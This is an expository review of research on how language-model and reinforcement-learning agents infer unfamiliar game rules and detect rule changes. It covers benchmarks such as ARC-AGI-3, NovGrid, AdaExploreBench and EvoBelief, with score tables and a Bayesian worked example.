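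The demonstrations always contain enough information to recover the rule, so failure cannot come from poor exploration. The rules differ across the eight tasks. In an override task, for example, one role always requires the same weapon, whatever the guardian's class. Four tasks concern weapons, and the other four concern procedures, where the guardian's traits determine which extra action the agent must perform, how often, or whether it comes before or after buying the weapon.

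An agent may simply try every weapon, so the score takes account of how many tries it needs. If checking every possibility takes $n$ tries and the agent succeeds on try $t$, its efficiency is

$$\frac{n/t - 1}{n - 1}$$

This efficiency is 1 for success on the first try and 0 for success on the last. With five possibilities, success on the third try gives about 0.17. The paper's worked example gives 0.42 because it leaves out the subtraction in the numerator. The action score is the average efficiency of successful attempts multiplied by the success rate. A separate score from 0 to 1 measures how well the agent can state the rule in words.

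These are averages over the four tasks of each type:

| Player | Weapons: acting | Weapons: stating the rule | Procedures: acting | Procedures: stating the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.02 |

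Zheng and colleagues write that people consistently outperformed all the models, but two models acted slightly better than people on the weapon tasks. People were ahead overall because they did better on procedures and at stating rules. Only seven people took part, and they lost some efficiency by mistyping names or going to the wrong place.

The researchers also asked two of the models directly for the right weapon or procedure, to check whether they could name solutions they had failed to carry out. GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy on these questions was 0.10 higher than its action score for weapons and 0.27 higher for procedures, so some of its failures were in carrying out a solution it could have named. Qwen3.5-27B also scored higher on the questions for weapons, but for procedures its action score was 0.11 higher. This may be because acting allows several tries and a direct answer allows only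 one. *SelfImprove-Bench* (2026) removes the extra tries from its version of the game by requiring the whole sequence of actions in one response.

Models can also act correctly without having inferred the rule. In one weapon task, the guardian's class determines whether its role sets the weapon's size or its colour. GPT-5.4-mini scored zero for stating this rule but 0.35 for acting. Its action score rose with the first few demonstrations and fell as more were added, although the additional ones made the rule easier to infer. An agent that copies weapons from the demonstrations would show this pattern. If one of the weapons it has seen is right, its chance of picking that weapon is one in two when it has seen two, but one in six when it has seen six.

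HERO'S JOURNEY measures how well agents follow arbitrary rules more than how well they overcome contrary beliefs. Replacing the names with nonsense syllables made no difference to GPT-5.4-mini and helped Qwen3.5-27B slightly on weapons. The models were fairly small, and each reply could contain at most 512 tokens, which left little room for reasoning, so the strongest models of late 2026 might do much better.

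### Three failures in 160 game records

In ARC-AGI-3, nobody demonstrates or states the rules, so an agent can go wrong at any point between its first observation and its plan. ARC Prize examined 160 replays and reasoning records from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 to find where the models went wrong. It wrote a correct strategy for each public game, had coding agents compare the models' reasoning with that strategy, and checked the findings by hand.

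The most common failure was to notice what an action did without working out how it served the goal. Opus 4.7 did this in the paint-container game. In another game, it had discovered by step 23 that it should rotate a shape and then place it. This did not help, because it tried to make whole shapes overlap, which was not the goal. By step 60, it was treating changes in the top row of the screen as a sign of progress.

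In the second failure, the model assumed that a new game had the rules of a familiar one. GPT-5.5 treated a game about key combinations as Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks. It treated the paint-container game as a simulation of falling sand, and also as Flood-It, a puzzle about spreading colour. Such a comparison can be a useful first guess, but the models used their actions to test features that the games didn't have.

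The third failure was passing a level without learning what the next one required. In a game with two characters and two targets, Opus 4.7 finished level 1 in 37 actions while falsely believing that a click teleported the active character. The level was easy enough to win without understanding the actual rule, but Opus took its success as confirmation of its belief. Level 2 required matching shapes and pushing them. Opus decided that it had to click each target to fill it, and never recovered.

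Opus tended to settle on a theory quickly and keep it even when it was wrong. GPT-5.5 tended to consider more possibilities and was more likely to mention the right one, but often failed to act on it. In a game with mirrored movement, GPT-5.5 identified the mirror effect but then considered Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi.

The harness may have contributed to GPT-5.5's indecision. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol lost its private reasoning after every action, and a model in that position might well reopen questions it had already settled. Lost reasoning is a less plausible explanation for Opus's mistake with the clicks, since Opus carried the same wrong idea from one level to the next. The evidence about GPT-5.5 is also less direct. Its standard runs returned no reasoning, so ARC Prize had to study it in a separate mode that asked for more explicit explanations.

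### What later models changed

Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, turned more of its observations into general rules. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, the model translated tasks into algebraic notation, independently worked out equations for reflections, and solved five games that no model had solved before. An equation for a reflection predicts where every mirrored move will end, so unlike a list of successful moves, it can carry over to a new level.

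By September, when ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra, frontier models that understood a game generally also played it efficiently. In these games, the models seem to have overcome most of their earlier difficulty in acting on rules they knew.

Many other current models still score close to zero on the games. ARC Prize's *Results* list 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, but 2.55% for Inkling 2 Small, which Thinking Machines released the same month. Inkling 2 Small scored 96.5% on the static puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, which include the examples needed to infer the rule. Its low score on the games could come from any of the three failures, poor exploration, or the harness.

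The near-perfect scores also do not measure the counterfactual gap. ARC-AGI-3's rules are unfamiliar, but its designers did not set out to contradict what players know. Learn2Play Bench comes closer with the game that rewards stealing a colleague's lunch, but it has no version of that game with ordinary office rules for comparison.

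## Noticing that a rule no longer holds

An agent that follows an unfamiliar rule correctly can still fail if the rule changes during play. Suppose a yellow key has opened a door twenty times but fails on the next try. The lock may be unreliable, which is noise, and the agent should try again. The key may work only under a condition that the agent has missed, such as having nothing else in its hands, and the agent should add that condition to its rule. Or the rule may have changed, so that a different key now opens the door, and the agent should look for the new rule.

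Repeating earlier tests is the most direct way to tell these causes apart. Suppose the key worked when the agent's hands were empty but failed when it was carrying a box. The agent can try the key several times with the box and several times without it. If the door opens with empty hands but never with the box, the agent had missed a condition. If it usually opens either way, the failure was noise. If it stays shut even with empty hands, the rule has probably changed.

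### How much one failure should count

Repeated tests use up actions, so the agent has to judge how seriously to take a failure. Suppose the rule has a 1% chance of changing for good before each try. The key fails 5% of the time under the old rule and 90% of the time after a change. Let $q$ be the probability, just before a try, that the rule has already changed. If the try fails, Bayes' rule gives

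$$P(\text{changed} \mid \text{failure}) = \frac{0.9\,q}{0.9\,q + 0.05\,(1-q)}$$

If the agent starts out sure that the old rule holds, $q$ is 0.01 at the first try, and one failure raises the probability of a change to about 15%. The rule may also change before the next try, which brings $q$ to about 0.16. A second failure then raises the probability to about 78%, and a third to 98%. If the second try succeeds instead, the probability drops to about 2%.

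With these numbers, the agent should try again after one failure and look for a new rule after two in a row. If the key failed 30% of the time under the old rule, a change would become more likely than not only after four failures in a row. If the key never failed under the old rule, one failure would prove that the rule had changed, unless the agent had missed a condition.

People come close to the ideal when there is no noise. *Prefrontal scaling of reward prediction error readout gates reinforcement-derived adaptive behavior* (2025) describes a task in which one of two options always brings a reward, the other never does, and the two occasionally swap. The first missing reward therefore shows that they have swapped. People switched options after 96% of unrewarded choices, and macaques after 71%.

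None of this helps an agent that ignores surprises. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) placed task solutions where language-model agents would come across them. In over 90% of attempts at AppWorld, a set of tasks that involve operating apps, agents saw documentation for a command that returns the complete solution, but they used the command in fewer than 7%. Engländer and colleagues conclude that agents use their environment to fetch information they expect, and rarely revise their strategy when they find something else. However, some agents may have avoided the command because it looked like cheating.

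### SAIL-ON and NovGrid

Research on changes during play predates language-model agents. In 2019 DARPA, the US military's research agency, invited proposals for a programme called SAIL-ON (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty). According to *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (2023), some teams built generators of novel situations, and others built agents to detect, characterise and cope with them. *NovPhy* (2023) explains that the programme defined novelty as a situation that violates an assumption in the agent's model of the world. This covers rule drift as well as new objects, new goals and changes in other agents' behaviour.

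Evaluators can measure detection and performance separately. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (2023) lists the share of trials in which an agent correctly detects the novelty, the number of instances it needs to do so, and its performance afterwards. *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) describes trials of 100 Monopoly games in which a novelty appears during one game and remains for the rest. The agent won 76% of games without novelty. With one hard type of novelty, it detected the change in only 32% of trials but won 82% of games. With another, it detected the change in 48% of trials but won just 29% of games. An agent can miss a change that hardly affects its strategy and keep winning, while a change it does detect may require a strategy it doesn't have.

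Balloch, Lin and colleagues (2022) built *NovGrid*, a small grid world in which a rule changes at a chosen episode. They call a change a barrier if it makes the best solution longer, a shortcut if it makes it shorter, and a delta if the length stays the same. In a delta test, they trained a PPO agent for 500,000 steps to open a door with one of two keys, then changed which key worked. The agent's reward fell almost to that of random play and took about 300,000 more steps to level off, at a lower value than before. Unlike policies whose weights are frozen after training, this agent kept learning, but it had no way to detect the change.

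In *Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Adapting to Open World Novelty*, Balloch, Peng and colleagues (2023) added such a detector. Their agent, WorldCloner, learns explicit rules alongside its policy and then stops learning. If the same rule makes two wrong predictions in a row, the agent starts learning again and practises in a simulation based on the corrected rules. The table shows how many steps three agents needed to recover on a larger grid, averaged over three runs.

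| Change | PPO | DreamerV2 | WorldCloner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different key opens the door | 2,250,000 | 530,000 | 980,000 |
| Deadly lava becomes safe | 139,000 | Never | 83,000 |
| Safe lava becomes deadly | 2,080,000 | 1,050,000 | 1,070,000 |

WorldCloner can correct a rule after a single observation, so most of its recovery time was probably spent retraining the neural network that chooses actions. A language model that works out the new rule can act on it without retraining.

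DreamerV2, the predecessor of DreamerV3, never discovered that the lava had become safe. Its policy trains only on experience simulated by its world model, which still predicted that lava was deadly. The policy therefore kept taking the longer route, and the world model never received an observation that would have corrected it. A change that opens a shortcut causes no failure, so an agent that relies on failures to detect changes will miss it. Balloch (2024), in *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, compared eleven exploration methods on a similar change, and only some of them found the shortcut.

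### Language models and card sorting

Psychologists use the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test to check whether people notice that a rule has changed. The player matches cards by colour, shape or number and learns only whether each match was right. After a run of correct matches, the rule changes without warning.

In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) gave the test to ten models, with the record of earlier moves in the input. The rule changed after five correct matches in a row. For each rule, the score is 5 divided by the number of guesses the player needed to get five in a row. A player who notices the change after one wrong guess and picks the right new rule at once scores 5/6, or 0.83.

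When the cards were described in text, the best models matched or exceeded the range of eleven people, whose average was 0.78 without the record and 0.84 with it. Weaker models had trouble with pictures of the cards, mostly after finding the right rule, when they either drifted away from it or went back to one that feedback had shown to be wrong. An earlier study, *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025), found that all but one of its models made more errors by persisting with an old rule than by answering at random.

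Recovering from a rule change is easy in card sorting because there are only a few possible rules and every card provides new evidence. The test is also well known, so a model's answers may already reflect that the rule changes.

### AdaExploreBench

*AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) made the search harder and the evidence harder to obtain. The benchmark, from October, has 256 episodes set in finance, healthcare, cybersecurity and manufacturing. In one episode, the agent supervises a factory's schedule. For each work order it sees eight numbers, such as the hours of labour remaining and the trend in the production line's output. It then picks one of four actions, from leaving the schedule alone to moving the order elsewhere.

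A hidden rule turns three of the eight numbers, called factors, into a score for how strongly to intervene. The rule belongs to one of four families:

- An additive rule takes a weighted sum, so a high value on one factor can make up for a low value on another.
- A conjunctive rule requires every factor to pass its threshold, so the factor with the smallest margin decides.
- A disjunctive rule requires only one factor to pass, so the factor with the largest margin decides.
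- A lexicographic rule checks the factors in order of priority and uses the first one whose margin is large enough to be decisive.

Suppose three factors, in order of priority, pass their thresholds by 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. A conjunctive rule uses 0.1 and a disjunctive rule uses 0.6. A lexicographic rule that ignores margins below 0.15 uses 0.3.

The agent knows the four families, but not which one applies, which factors matter or whether the rule will change. There are 56 ways to choose three factors from eight. As each of the three rises, the required action can become either stronger or weaker, so each family has 448 combinations.

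Each episode has 12 batches of eight cases. Before each batch, the agent can invent up to 16 cases, called probes, and see what each of the four actions would earn. After the fifth, sixth or seventh batch, the rule changes without notice. One factor stops mattering, another takes its place, and the effect of a third reverses. In the factory, the agent at first needs to act more strongly when output is falling, but after the change it needs to do so when output is rising.

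The harness deletes the cases and choices of earlier batches from the agent's input, but keeps the amounts earned and the results of the agent's probes. The agent can therefore notice a change from a drop in earnings, but it needs new probes to find out what changed.

### Calibrated accuracy and the main results

The main measure, calibrated accuracy, gives partial credit for nearly correct choices. For each case, the researchers rescale the utilities of the four actions so that the worst is 0 and the best is 1. If $\bar{p}$ is the agent's average on this scale and $\bar{b}$ is the average expected from random choice, then

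$$\mathrm{CA} = \frac{\bar{p} - \bar{b}}{1 - \bar{b}}$$

Random choice thus scores 0% on average, and perfect choice scores 100%. In one factory case, the four actions were worth 0.14, 0.50, −0.31 and −0.33. On this case alone, the second-best action would score 28% and the worst −66%.

The table gives calibrated accuracy in the normal test and in three variations. In the first variation, the rule never changes. In the second, earlier cases and choices stay in the agent's input. In the third, the agent must make a minimum number of probes before every batch.

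| Model | Normal test | Distinct probes, normal test | No rule change | Evidence kept | Forced probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67.3% | 88 | – | – | – |
| GPT-6 Sol | 61.9% | 99 | 62.5% | 66.6% | 54.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 52.9% | 113 | 67.6% | 70.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.7% | 42 | 50.6% | 33.8% | 38.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 35.1% | 23 | 41.1% | 51.5% | 32.3% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 20.6% | 13 | 22.8% | 36.5% | 22.0% |
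| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.3% | 8 | 12.4% | 28.2% | 14.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.1% | 5 | 8.7% | 13.8% | 4.1% |

Wang, Lai and colleagues did not test any Claude model, GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4, so the results do not show how well the strongest models of late 2026 handle rule drift. They also left Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best model in the normal test, out of the variations.

Removing the rule change raised scores by 6.2 points on average, and keeping the evidence raised them by 9.4. These averages leave out Qwen3.5-9B. With it included, they are 5.3 and 10.3 points.

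Models varied widely around these averages. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gained 14.7 points when the rule stayed the same. The two weakest models gained less than one point because they had barely learned the original rule, so changing it could not lower their scores much.

GPT-6 Sol also gained only 0.6 points. The researchers attribute this to the model already handling the change nearly as well as a constant rule. But it may also have stopped exploring before it fully understood the constant rule, since it made only 57 distinct probes when the rule stayed the same, compared with 99 in the normal test.

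Keeping earlier cases visible helped every model tested except Qwen3.8-27B, which lost 3.9 points. With those cases available, it made 17 distinct probes instead of 42 and almost never repeated an earlier probe after the rule changed. Much of the evidence it had available reflected the old rule.

Forcing the agents to probe more did not help on average. GPT-6 Luna tripled its probes to 68, but its score fell by 2.8 points. GPT-6 Sol's score fell by 7.9 points. The researchers suspect that the agents chose uninformative probes, though they did not measure probe quality directly.

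### What the agents missed after the change

In the normal test, the six models that had learned something lost an average of 26.9 points in the first batch after the change. In the last two batches, they were still 7 to 19 points below their earlier levels.

The researchers also asked the agents which factors mattered, once before the change and once at the end. Agents gave the same description both times in 36% of episodes overall, but the rate was 66% for GPT-6 Luna and only 12% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Most models were more likely to identify what had changed in episodes where they repeated more of their earlier probes, which is consistent with repeated tests helping to expose a change.

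The agents recognised 34% of the changes to which factors mattered, but only 11% of the reversals. Some of this gap comes from the scoring, because a reversal counts as recognised only if the agent had the factor's direction right both before and after the change.

In the factory episode, GPT-6 Sol had evidence that the effect of the output trend had reversed, but missed it. After the change, it made two probes that differed only in that trend. When the trend went from falling to rising, a strong action became more valuable and a weak one less valuable, so rising output now called for stronger action. But for an order on a line whose output was falling sharply, the agent chose the strongest action, the worst of the four choices. At the end, it correctly named the new factor but still described the trend's effect in the old direction. Not every failure can be explained by poor probes, since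 here the agent ran a suitable experiment and drew the wrong conclusion.

### EvoBelief and the switched key

An agent could handle drift more reliably if its harness kept track of which rules the evidence still supports. Li and colleagues list checking when learned rules still apply as a problem for future methods. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *EvoBelief*, also from October, built a system that does this while the language model's weights stay fixed:

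1. When a result contradicts a prediction, or the agent needs to know something before it can decide, the system forms a hypothesis that an action has a certain result under a certain condition.
2. It tests the hypothesis against later observations or runs an experiment, after fixing what would count for and against it.
3. The hypothesis becomes a rule that can guide actions only after support from at least two episodes and two different sets of objects.
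4. If a counterexample appears, the system narrows the rule to the cases that the remaining evidence supports. If too little evidence remains, the rule loses its influence but can regain it later.
5. If repeated counterexamples leave the rule with no support, the system retires it.

Narrowing a rule is the right response to a missed condition, and retiring it is the right response to a real change.

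The test for drift uses MiniGrid, the grid world on which NovGrid is based. The agent has 24 steps to unlock a door and lift a box in the next room. Of the three keys, the red one matches the door but never opens it. The blue key works for 20 episodes, then the green key works for the next 20, and the agent isn't told about the change. Two harder versions add a permanent rule that contradicts what a language model would predict.

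The researchers compared EvoBelief with two other agents, all using Claude Haiku 4.5. One predicts results using only the model's prior knowledge. The other, WorldEvolver, updates a memory of past transitions and facts. The table shows the percentage of episodes each agent solved before and after the switch, with 60 episodes in each half.

| Version | Prior knowledge only | WorldEvolver | EvoBelief |
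|---|---|---|---|
| Key switch only | 48.3, then 50.0 | 20.0, then 26.7 | 83.3, then 78.3 |
| Box lifts only with the door shut and hands empty | 0, then 0 | 0, then 0 | 61.7, then 95.0 |
| Key only unlocks the door, which then opens with empty hands | 1.7, then 0 | 6.7, then 16.7 | 78.3, then 81.7 |

EvoBelief clearly learned rules that the other agents did not, and it kept succeeding after the switch. But the comparison is weak evidence that it recovers better than they do, because neither of them had learned the first key's rule well enough for the switch to hurt its performance. Nor does EvoBelief's rise from 61.7% to 95.0% show that the switch helped, because it spent many of the early episodes working out the permanent rule about the box, which still held after the switch.

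In one run, EvoBelief planned with the rule for the blue key through episode 20, but the rule failed in episodes 21 and 22. EvoBelief then set aside the old evidence and experimented again. It succeeded in episode 24, and an experiment confirmed the rule for the green key in episode 26. It therefore took at most 96 steps after the switch to succeed again, while PPO took about 300,000 to level off in NovGrid. But the agents are very different, because EvoBelief starts with prior knowledge of what keys are for, from its language model, whereas PPO learned from reward alone.

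EvoBelief solved 69.6% of episodes on three new sets of layouts for the two harder versions, while the agent with only prior knowledge solved 1.3%. When the researchers also shuffled the names of colours and rooms, EvoBelief solved 80.8%, so its success did not depend on particular names.

The system needed both active experiments and a planner that could use learned rules. Without the experiments, its success rate fell from 79.2% to 0.4%, because it never gathered enough independent support for the critical rules. The rate fell to the same level when the planner could not use learned rules. In a separate set of episodes, the complete system solved 69.6%. A version that learned rules but never carried out the plans based on them still solved 57.1%, because its experiments sometimes opened the door or moved the agent closer to the box.

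Requiring more than one supporting observation before a rule could guide actions made almost no difference. Without this requirement, the system still solved 68.3% of episodes, which the researchers report as a null result. MiniGrid has no noise, so one observation is already strong evidence and a second adds little.

A noisy environment would be a harder test of the system's fixed counts. If a lock fails 30% of the time, two given tries will both fail in 9% of cases even when the rule hasn't changed. Wang, Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that environments with chance events need statistical tests instead of fixed counts.
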